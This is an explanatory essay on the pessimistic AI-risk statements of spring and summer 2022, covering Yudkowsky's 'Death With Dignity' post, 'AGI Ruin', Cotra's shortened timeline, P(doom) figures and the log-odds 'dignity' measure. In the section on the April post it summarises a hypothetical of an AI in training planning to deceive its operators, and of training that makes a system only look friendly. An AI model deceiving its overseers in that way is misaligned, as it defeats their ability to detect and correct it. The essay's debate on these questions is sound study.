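# Short-timeline and high-doom statements by AI-risk thinkers in spring and summer 2022

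## The people, the terms and the order of events in 2022

Between April and September 2022, several people who worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence said publicly that humanity would probably not survive it, that it would arrive sooner than they had thought, or both. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer who had worried about the subject for almost two decades. On 1 April he published the post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", and in June he published "AGI Ruin", a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe. In August Ajeya Cotra, who had written the field's most influential forecast of when such AI would arrive, moved her central estimate ten years earlier.

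Google, OpenAI and DeepMind announced a run of striking AI models in the same months. How far the statements can be read as a reaction to those models depends on who was speaking, what they meant by their numbers, and which models had come out by the day they wrote.

### Who spoke, and where

The gloomiest statements came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's own account, the founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such systems safe. In 2022 Nate Soares was its executive director. Rob Bensinger ran its research communications and often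 explained his colleagues' views online.

MIRI had little research of its own to be hopeful about by then. Soares had written in December 2020 that the programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and over the next two years the staff looked for better plans, debated other researchers and wrote up their background views. Part of the 2022 output therefore appeared because people at MIRI had decided to write down what they thought.

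Paul Christiano had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he still ran. He took the danger seriously but thought disaster much less likely than Yudkowsky did. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) introduced Cotra as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. This grantmaking foundation had some $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field according to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Cotra's work. In 2020 it asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Her 169-page answer compared the computation needed to train such a system with estimates drawn from brains and from evolution, hence the name "biological anchors".

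Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training who joined OpenAI in 2022, had been arguing for some years that very capable AI could arrive within the decade. At the start of spring 2022, Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, disagreed. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called one of the April warnings "strongly overstated" and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

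Most of the argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Its users vote on one another's posts, debate them at length in the comments, and tend to state beliefs as probabilities. Many of them also belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. The LessWrong post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) therefore appealed to people who could redirect grants and talent. The user who wrote it wondered whether Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was the person to pull the alarm.

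### What the numbers measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do, though authors draw the line in different places. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger ties general intelligence to "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics" and other things that evolution never selected for. This definition is based on ability, so a system could meet it in a laboratory before anything outside had changed.

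Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra gave a measurable version in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and transformative AI would make it double every two and a half, raising annual growth from roughly 3% to roughly 32%. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. Barnett, for instance, saw a huge gap between AI that does well on a handful of tests and AI that reshapes the economy, so he could expect rapid progress on the tests without expecting transformation soon after.

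A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. People usually quote the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median, 2052, doesn't show how likely arrival is much earlier or later, so two people with the same median can disagree widely about the next ten years.

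*P(doom)* is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as forum slang, but by 2023, MIRI later reported, the majority leader of the US Senate was using it to open a meeting on AI. The figures are easy to misread because some people assume that AGI arrives when they give theirs, while others include the chance that it doesn't. Someone who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 25% chance of causing disaster if it does, can truthfully answer either 25% or 20%.

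*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for solving it, so his pessimism does not come from demanding a perfect machine. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

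The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, *p*/(1−*p*). The *log odds* are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit, to the log odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −10.0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | +1.0 |
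| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +6.6 |

On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 50% to 67%. That matters to someone who thinks survival very unlikely, because a project that barely changes the percentage can still roughly double the odds. Yudkowsky built his April post on this idea. One reader's summary of the post, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, includes the instruction to maximise the log odds of humanity's survival.

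Log odds are also the natural scale for an *update*, a change in a stated probability in response to evidence or argument. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence shifts the log odds by the same number of bits whatever the starting probability. That number depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a new language model is four times as likely to appear in 2022 if AGI is coming by 2035 as it is otherwise. Anyone who accepts that ratio should add two bits, which moves a forecast of 10% to 31% and a forecast of 50% to 80%.

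### Soon and deadly are different claims

When someone expects AGI is a separate question from how dangerous they think it will be. One person can expect it in 2060 and be almost certain that it will kill everyone, while another expects it in 2028 and sees little danger, perhaps because they think alignment will turn out to be ordinary engineering. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who went through Yudkowsky's list point by point in *On AGI Ruin*, similarly separated the discussion of when AGI will kill us from that of how or why it will.

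The quantities do affect each other, since a later arrival leaves more time for research. How much this matters depends on how hard a person thinks alignment is. Suppose one researcher gives humanity a 60% chance of solving alignment in forty years and a 30% chance in ten. If she becomes convinced that AGI is ten years away instead of forty, her P(doom) rises from 40% to 70%. A second researcher, who puts those chances at 3% and 1%, would go from 97% to 99% after the same update. His shift is much smaller in percentage points, but the two are nearly the same size in log odds, at 1.8 bits for her and 1.6 for him.

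This makes reports of how the 2022 models changed people's P(doom) hard to interpret. A researcher who is already almost certain of doom can see strong new evidence and still give much the same number. Yudkowsky is near that end of the scale, though he does not hold that alignment is impossible in principle. He grants in *AGI Ruin* that people could manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but argues that they will get neither.

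### The order of events

LessWrong dates posts in Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of California in spring and summer, so a post published in Berkeley in the evening has the next day's date.

- **29 March:** DeepMind publishes Chinchilla, a language model that outperforms larger ones because it trained on more text.
- **1 April** (2 April in Universal Time): Yudkowsky posts "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy".
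- **4 April:** Google announces PaLM, a very large language model.
- **6 April:** OpenAI announces DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions.
- **8 April:** The "fire alarm" post appears on LessWrong; its author withdraws the call on 10 April.
- **9 April:** Barnett and Besiroglu offer their bet in reply.
- **12 May:** DeepMind presents Gato, a single network that plays video games, captions images and controls a robot arm.
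- **5 June:** Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".
- **19 June:** Christiano replies with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer".
- **3 August:** Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brings her forecast forward.

The order of events matters most in the first days of April. Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity" three days before Google announced PaLM and five days before DALL-E 2, so neither model can have prompted the post unless he had private word of them. Chinchilla, which was then three days old, is the only model on the list that could have prompted it.

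The "fire alarm" post came at the end of that week, and its author pointed to "the past week's worth of papers", including PaLM. The post's text has changed slightly since then. The passage that Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) copied that month contains a link to DALL-E 2, but the text now on LessWrong does not.

"AGI Ruin" was published on 5 June, after the release of every model on the list, so it looks like the better candidate for a reaction to them. But a publication date is weak evidence of when an author came to believe something, and some readers of the April post had already seen a private draft in which Yudkowsky set out his arguments for doom. Model release dates have a similar weakness, because people inside the laboratories knew the results before anyone else did.

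### Three tests

It is hard to tell how far the statements of 2022 rested on that year's models and how far on views their authors already held, because no one can observe what they would have said without PaLM. Three kinds of evidence bear on the question, but each can mislead when used alone.

One clue is what a statement cites. An author who names a model and explains what it changed has given at least a first-hand account of the update. A missing citation is only weak evidence that a model had no influence, because people leave out what they assume their readers know. People also cite whatever was in the news that week to illustrate a belief they have held for ten years.

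An author's earlier statements are also evidence. If Yudkowsky made an argument in 2015, a model from 2022 can't be the reason he first believed it. The model could still have made him more confident or prompted him to publish, so a match between old and new texts shows where the argument came from but not whether he came to hold it more strongly. Earlier numerical estimates can help with that question, and they exist for several of these people.

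The last test is whether people who saw the same models but held other views also changed their forecasts. Everyone on LessWrong could read the PaLM announcement on the same day. If it was strong evidence for short timelines, forecasters with long timelines should have shifted as well, by a similar number of bits, even if their final estimates still differed widely. If only the people who were already alarmed grew more alarmed, their prior views probably explain most of the change. But someone who had expected a model like PaLM in about 2022 had no reason to update when it appeared, so a forecaster like Kokotajlo could have kept the same timelines all year even if the models were excellent evidence that he had been right.

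## What the same people had said in earlier years

If the models of 2022 had convinced people at MIRI that disaster was coming, their earlier estimates of the risk should be noticeably lower. Soares gave a figure as early as 2014, and several of his colleagues gave theirs in 2021. Yudkowsky's views are harder to reconstruct because he rarely attached a percentage or a year to them.

### Estimates of doom, 2014 to 2021

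In 2014, before he became MIRI's executive director, Soares reportedly saw only a 5% chance of "programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI". The figure apparently comes from a Financial Times story by Richard Waters, which MIRI (2014) recommended that October as "a good piece". When Bensinger cited the figure in 2022, he warned that it was a journalist's paraphrase. A failure of safeguards is also not quite the same as extinction. Still, a 95% chance of failure is very gloomy, and Soares gave it three years before Google researchers published the transformer, the network design used in GPT-3 and PaLM.

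He did not stick to that figure. In January 2015 AI researchers met people who worried about the technology's risks at a conference in Puerto Rico, and Soares came away impressed by how cooperative people were and how well some of the key people understood the problem. For a time he gave humanity a double-digit chance of success. This may have been a small change, since going from 5% to 10% adds only about one bit to the log odds. He later told Bensinger that he had lowered his estimate again when the political situation got worse, and separately when he decided that those key people understood less than he had thought. The reasons he gave for these changes all concerned people and politics, not what an AI system could do.

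Yudkowsky's estimate rose much further. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasting record in June 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel (2022) reports that Yudkowsky recalled his credence in doom in the early 2010s as "around the 50% range", and describes it as virtually 100% by spring 2022. These two figures don't show how much of the increase came before that year's models.

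Some of the pessimism may have come from the failure of MIRI's own research. In 2017 the institute began a programme, most of it unpublished, to find new foundations for building AI that people could align. The aim was to avoid relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which engineers train neural networks. After two years the staff felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep the programme as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue parts of the work.

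MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own plan and remained "quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals" that they had seen. Someone in that position has good reason to lower their estimate of survival even if they have learned nothing new about AI capabilities. But capabilities did play some part in the decision, since Soares said that one reason for giving up was that the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI might be. OpenAI had released GPT-3 that year, which may have affected his sense of how much time was left, though MIRI did not mention it.

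The best numbers from before 2022 come from a survey that Bensinger ran between 3 and 26 May 2021. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, reports that it reached about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university institutes, and that 44 replied. He asked them how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons:

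1. humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research;
2. AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

The median answers among all respondents were 20% and 30%. Seventeen of the people he contacted worked at MIRI, and five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation. Those five answered the question about unintended behaviour with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so even the lowest answer was more than twice the median for all respondents.

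The question doesn't mention extinction, so these figures aren't quite P(doom). A pleasant future that falls far short of what was possible could count as "drastically less". One respondent answered 50% to the question about unintended behaviour, but added that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. The wording probably mattered less to the respondent who answered 98% and 96% and wrote of expecting "instant death and empty optimizers producing paperclips". That respondent may have been the MIRI researcher who gave 96%, though the replies were anonymous.

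MIRI did not have a single view either. In log odds, 66% is about 1 bit and 98% is 5.6, so the lowest and highest of these five answers were further apart than the 66% answer was from the median respondent's. Twelve of the 17 were not in the sample, so the true spread could be wider or narrower. Bensinger wrote in April 2022 that he did not think the range had changed much in the year since. This was his impression, not a second poll, but he worked with these people.

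He was less accurate about what the rest of the field thought. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical problems. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 people who fitted his description (58%) answered above 10%. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that his original claim had been too confident.

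The closest match to the April 2022 post is *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an edited transcript that MIRI published in November 2021. It records an online chat from early September of that year, in which Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of invited people. Someone asked what he would have researchers work on if he were dictator. He replied that he didn't know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he could see no way out through hard work alone. He thought the best hope was a miracle, meaning some welcome event that his picture of the world had wrongly ruled out. People could prepare for one without knowing what it would be, and in MIRI's copy of the transcript he says that this probably looks like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events he expected, in which everyone dies.

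When another participant asked whether the problem was mainly technical or social, Yudkowsky said it was technical. He thought that even if a handful of projects or governments cooperated well, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI unless they were willing to risk nuclear war. He was scathing about most safety research. He thought Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but praised him as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas.

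Yudkowsky had expressed both the despair and the idea of dying with dignity almost seven months before the April post, and the public could read them at least four months before it, so he cannot have got them from Chinchilla, PaLM, DALL-E 2 or Gato. The transcript does not show why he made "Death With Dignity" the title of a post on 1 April, rather than in November or not at all. He may also have grown more confident, since he gave no percentage in September. A rise from 95% to 99% would multiply his odds of doom about fivefold, as much as a rise from 50% to 84%, and a reader of the two texts would hardly notice. In 2022 Bensinger guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky had moved by small steps over the years from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier".

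### Yudkowsky's remarks on timing

It is harder to tell whether Yudkowsky's timeline changed in 2022. He wrote in December 2021 that he considered "naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and that he had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because the numbers might be stupider than the intuitions. The other evidence of his earlier views is a bet, an essay and a few remarks about children.

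Bryan Caplan, an economist who thought Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, made the bet with him in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 immediately, so Yudkowsky gets some use out of the money even if he turns out to be right. If unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Caplan wins if any biological humans are "still running around on the surface of the Earth".

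Astral Codex Ten describes this as 50-50 odds on 2030, offered "not totally seriously". The implied odds depend on the interest rate, however. Write *p* for the probability that unaligned AI ends the world in time, and *r* for the yearly interest rate after inflation. Over the 13 years of the bet, Yudkowsky breaks even when

(1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³ = 100.

If *r* is zero, *p* is 50%, and if *r* is 2%, *p* is 35%. At about 5.5%, *p* falls to zero, because $100 would double by 2030 at that rate. Caplan saw this and said the bet was mainly that interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

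Yudkowsky's motives make the odds even less informative. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, including one that AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. This gave him the joking idea of getting Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival, and he warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". But he added that his gut feeling, when he imagined what to ask for, was that a world that lasted until 2030 was the most he could reasonably request. That remark is better evidence of his views than the odds are, and it suggests that five years before PaLM he already found disaster in the 2020s easy to imagine.

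*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a long dialogue attacking Cotra's forecast, which had a median of 2052. Most of it argues against her method of using biology to estimate when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky separately held that her dates were too late according to his own model. He had a rule against naming years, so he conceded only that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050".

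His next dated remark came on 2 December 2022, after all the models of spring and summer and two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote on Twitter that he didn't expect anyone to get AGI just by making ChatGPT bigger, and guessed that "it takes surprisingly long from here". As an illustration, he said parents conceiving a child that day might have "a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten", which an American child conceived then would start in 2028 or 2029. In March 2023, in an article calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, he described people in the field grieving as a daughter lost her first tooth, because they thought she would not get a chance to grow up. Children usually lose a first tooth at about six, so she would reach adulthood in about 2035.

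| Date | What Yudkowsky said or did | Event in question | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Bet with Caplan | Unaligned AI ends the world | A serious possibility before 2030 |
| December 2021 | Conceded a median "well before 2050" | AGI arrives | More likely than not before 2050, perhaps long before |
| December 2022 | "Fair chance" of reaching kindergarten | AI kills everyone | Perhaps even odds by 2028 or 2029 |
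| March 2023 | Daughter who may not grow up | AI kills everyone | Probably before about 2035 |

This table can be read as showing a sudden change in his timeline. One LessWrong reader took the 2021 essay to imply a median of about 2040. Another combined the remarks of 2021 to 2023 with some bets on an online prediction market and arrived at 2029. If both were right, and his timeline changed only in 2022, it shortened by about eleven years that year.

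But reading the 2017 bet just as literally gives a date near 2030. Yudkowsky would then have moved his forecast a decade later between 2017 and 2021, while AI was improving quickly, and moved it earlier again the next year. It's much more likely that the remarks are too vague to compare this way. "Well before 2050" fits a median of 2030 as easily as one of 2042, and the remarks about children combine his timeline with his confidence that AGI would be deadly. The remarks show no break in 2022, but he could have made an update as large as Cotra's ten years without it showing in them.

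Other people at MIRI were willing to give numbers, though years apart. In 2017 the institute reported that its researchers disagreed about timelines but collectively saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not be built by 2035. Their estimates had moved earlier over the previous year or two. Soares later gave 85% odds of AGI by 2070, partly because he thought AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go. MIRI placed this figure at the start of the September 2021 discussion because the participants had said little about timing. An 85% chance by 2070 is compatible with a median in the 2030s or 2040s, so Soares could endorse a very bleak outlook without believing that AGI was a few years away.

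In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll, and their median timeline was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years because one person answered 52. The typical MIRI researcher's date had probably moved earlier since 2017, although the people polled had changed too and nobody has published a comparable figure for the years between. Looking back on this period, MIRI's leaders wrote that "we already had short timelines" before the launches of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which both came out after the summer of 2022. The two models still impressed some of them more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms.

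### Kokotajlo's forecast of the models to come

Kokotajlo, whose timelines were already short, posted "What 2026 looks like" on LessWrong in August 2021. It describes the next five years as if they had already happened. He worked forward a year at a time, asking what would most plausibly follow from the year before and making each entry as realistic as he could. The story ends in 2026, before anyone has built AGI.

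In the entry for 2022, GPT-3 is finally obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have very large transformers trained on images and video as well as text, and excitement about them is growing. He also wrote at length about propaganda and censorship, which he expected AI to make cheaper and more effective.

Eight months later Google announced PaLM, and DeepMind presented Gato the month after that. Neither matched his description in every respect, because PaLM learned from text alone and Gato was small. But the year was broadly going as he had written, so when he commented on Gato in May 2022, he had already been expecting something like it.

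### Garfinkel's list of earlier forecasts

Garfinkel used Yudkowsky's earlier statements to ask whether anyone should trust his 2022 views. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum two weeks after "AGI Ruin", he argued that readers should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates more than to those of other clever people who had thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

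Two of his examples are forecasts whose dates have passed. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought that his own small team would build an AI that surpassed human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. These forecasts show that Yudkowsky has long been capable of expecting the end within a decade or so, but not that he has always expected it from AI. At that point he thought superintelligence was the way to prevent a nanotechnology disaster, and he came to fear AI itself a few years later.

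Garfinkel also counts Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson against him. Yudkowsky pictured a small group of programmers in a basement, with a few deep insights and modest computers, building an AI that rewrites its own code and soon overtakes everyone. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on the amount of knowledge a system would need. Garfinkel thought that such an extreme prediction had needed much stronger arguments than Yudkowsky gave, and that the following decade had fit Hanson's view better, because progress had taken huge amounts of computation and data. PaLM, for example, took one of the world's largest companies to train, so it was, if anything, evidence against the basement story. Yudkowsky's confidence in doom nevertheless rose between 2008 and 2022. Either he had come to rely on arguments that did not depend on that story, or he was slow to give up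 a conclusion when part of the original case for it weakened.

The remaining examples concern the strength of arguments. Garfinkel thought the early-2010s case for AI risk had gaps too large for it to justify even a 50% probability, partly because it relied on a very sudden takeoff, meaning a jump from ordinary AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. He also objected to mid-2010s arguments that tried to use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave. He could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had said what lessons he drew from his failed forecasts for his current one.

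Several replies objected that the list was unfair. Garfinkel had admitted in the post that he had cherry-picked it. Yudkowsky was about twenty in 1999, and on his website he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person". The 2001 forecast came with a warning that it was only a guess. Yudkowsky and many others still thought he had been right about takeoff, so they saw no error for him to acknowledge. He had also brought up the 1999 forecast himself, in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines", where he mocked "a certain teenaged futurist" and pointed out that hardly anyone in 1999 put probability distributions on such things. He admitted there that he had been wrong, but gave little reason to think he would be less wrong now.

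Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, made a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought that people who break new ground always make some bad predictions, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought people should correct Yudkowsky's numbers for overconfidence and still take his outlook seriously. In his example, a research organisation is worth funding only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true, and Yudkowsky gives them 90% while Ngo gives them 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight, with the other 70% on Ngo's own view, produces a combined probability of 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 20.5%. That is about twice Ngo's figure, and he thought a factor of two rarely decides whether to make a grant in so uncertain a field.

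Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought the exact numbers could matter far more than that. He assumed Yudkowsky's probability of doom from AI was about 99.99%. At that figure, work to prevent a human-made pandemic from wiping out humanity would make a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. At 50%, it would make a difference in half of cases, so a funder who moved from 99.99% to 50% would value the same work 5,000 times as highly. Ngo answered that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's figure for doom without also adopting his very low opinion of what money could do about it. Ngo's point is correct, but it doesn't reduce the difference between 50% and 99.99% to anything near a factor of two.

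Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly defended his claim about how much people should defer, and that he might have left out the example about rational choice. He stood by the charge of a bias towards dramatic predictions. He did not accept some critics' comparison of the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, since few people in their early twenties start an organisation and devote years of work to a disaster they expect within the decade.

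He also said that he had read through the old mailing lists and papers a few years earlier and made some notes, but decided to write the post only after seeing the reaction to "Death With Dignity", which had alarmed a great many people while offering almost no argument. He concluded that they were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky believed it.

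## The "Death With Dignity" post of April 2022

Garfinkel's complaint is fair as far as the technical case goes. In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", Yudkowsky hardly explains why alignment should be so difficult, which he left to "AGI Ruin" two months later. Most of the post is about how people should behave once they think they will fail. It opens with a story about a warning that nobody acts on.

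### A warning that changes nothing

Yudkowsky starts by dismissing the research he knows best. He says that MIRI hasn't solved alignment and at least knows it, and that Christiano's schemes are far too complicated to work before DeepMind destroys the world. He is kinder about Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded the year before. He thinks that at the current rate of progress, Olah's methods might one day let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system in training could be planning to deceive its operators.

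In the story, the managers ask what they should do about the warning, and nobody can tell them, because spotting a plan to deceive doesn't show anyone how to build a system that won't make such plans. So they carry on, reasoning that the warning is speculative, that rival laboratories are close behind, and that stopping wouldn't save anyone if the pessimists are right. Soon the warning signal disappears. Yudkowsky adds that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, so he doesn't think the problem is mainly getting people to listen.

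Yudkowsky's story depends heavily on the engineers having no remedy. If they could fix the system in three months, and the laboratory were six months ahead of its rivals, the managers would have little reason to ignore the warning. He supports this part of the story only with the claim that training an AI to look friendly will not make it friendly in a way that lasts once its abilities extend far beyond the situations it was trained on. One reader who had seen the private draft of the full argument upvoted the post but called it a rant, and "opaque and confusing" compared with the draft.

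### Counting in doublings

Yudkowsky then argues that few people can work hard to double a chance of survival that is close to zero, because it will still be close to zero afterward. He suggests aiming for "dignity", which he defines as humanity's log odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, however low the odds were.

He pictures this with what he calls the logistic success curve. If *x* is the log odds in bits, the probability of survival is

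*p* = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ˣ).

Plotted against *x*, this is an S-shaped curve, almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Two projects that each earn one bit can therefore add very different amounts of probability:

| Chance of survival | Odds | Bits gained | Probability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 1 to 999 → 1 to 499 | 1.0 | 0.1 points |
| 33.3% → 50% | 1 to 2 → 1 to 1 | 1.0 | 16.7 points |

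The second project adds 167 times as much probability as the first. For a population of eight billion, the second saves 1.3 billion lives on average and the first saves 8 million. Saving 8 million lives is still well worth a career, and Yudkowsky wants the new unit to give people roughly that feeling.

Each bit doubles the odds of survival, so starting from a 0.1% chance, three bits would raise it to only 0.8%, but ten would raise it to just over 50%. Yudkowsky admits that with enough dignity humanity might not die at all, but he tells readers not to get their hopes up. He expects a handful of projects to add a few bits and bad news to take others away.

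He also uses the curve to explain his own effort. He writes that he fought hardest when survival seemed to be around 50% likely, where the curve is steepest and a little effort adds about 250 times as much probability as it does at 0.1%. He says he burned himself out to some degree, doesn't regret it, and is now working a little less hard.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why someone would change goals like this. People who believe that nothing they do is likely to work often do nothing. They could try to change that habit, but this is hard. They could persuade themselves that their chances are good, but a false belief distorts other beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Changing the goal does less damage, because a person can try to improve the log odds while keeping an accurate picture of the world.

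Using log odds instead of probability usually makes no difference to which plan is best, since anything that raises the probability of survival also raises the log odds. The two measures can favour different plans when one plan is a gamble. One commenter compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a plan that has an even chance of leaving humanity at 0.1% or at 1%. The gamble is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log odds are −8.3 bits, equivalent to a chance of only 0.32%, so someone who maximised average log odds would turn it down. They might even avoid learning useful facts, because new information also spreads out the possible estimates.

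Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short term. He compared them to a gambler staking only part of his money on each bet, which makes sense if the gambler expects many more bets and no single enormous win. In the long run, he said, people should care about the probability itself. This answers the objection, but the post doesn't explain it.

Christiano disliked most of the post's wording and disagreed with most of its factual claims, but he liked the measure because it let people with very different P(doom)s agree on the value of a piece of work. He wrote that a huge research advance might lower his own estimate of doom from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but the two are similar in log odds, at 1.2 and 1.0 bits.

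### Comforting assumptions, lies and broken rules

The rest of the post is a set of questions and answers, mostly about what despair might tempt people to do. An imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone dies anyway if it doesn't. Yudkowsky answers that people who reason this way never stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes four independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.16% chance of being the real one.

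He also thinks people overrate their schemes. In a field this new and unforgiving, he writes, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance, and even a plan that looked certain to him might work half the time. He expects to be wrong about many things but doesn't expect the surprises to be pleasant. He compares this to rocketry, where an engineer's misunderstanding usually causes an explosion and very rarely produces a rocket that needs half the fuel. If a lucky surprise does come, he thinks the people able to use it will be those who kept an accurate view of their situation. He had called such a surprise a "miracle" in the 2021 discussion.

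Taken literally, the rule about 40% plans makes it hard to see which projects could earn any dignity. One reader sensibly suggested that no available plan would succeed alone, but many smaller efforts could make a surprising plan more likely to work when somebody finds one. Olah's research would be one such effort.

The questioner next proposes lying about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky objects that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say. If hope did appear, those who had lied would have to coordinate with everyone they had deceived, who would have no reason to believe them.

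Yudkowsky begins his argument against breaking ethical rules with the example of robbing a bank to feed the poor. Some people immediately consider that the robber may get caught, that trust will suffer and that others may copy him. Others count only the benefit to the poor and conclude that reasoning from consequences favours robbery. Yudkowsky thinks this second group should stop reasoning that way and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He adds that "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," because no available crime would actually save the world.

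A commenter suggested using propaganda to bring about an agreed halt to AI research and chip production. Yudkowsky asked how likely it was that this would work and that the world would survive after gaining three or six more years. The commenter conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was then to do the bad thing and almost certainly die anyway.

That reply depends on his pessimism. Someone who thinks six more years would give researchers an even chance of solving alignment could accept everything else he says and still find the trade tempting. The arguments about trust and poor judgement are stronger, since they would apply at any level of risk.

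### What was a joke

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, and its last set of questions includes one about whether it is all a joke. He answers "Why, of course!" and then describes the post as a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever got so desperate. Asked how to choose between these two versions of reality, he advises working out which one is true. Many readers were left unsure what he believed, and one said the answer was a lie if he really was this pessimistic. Yudkowsky replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that a man who says he is a teapot deceives nobody. But that is because everyone knows he isn't a teapot, and many readers plainly did not know whether Yudkowsky had given up hope.

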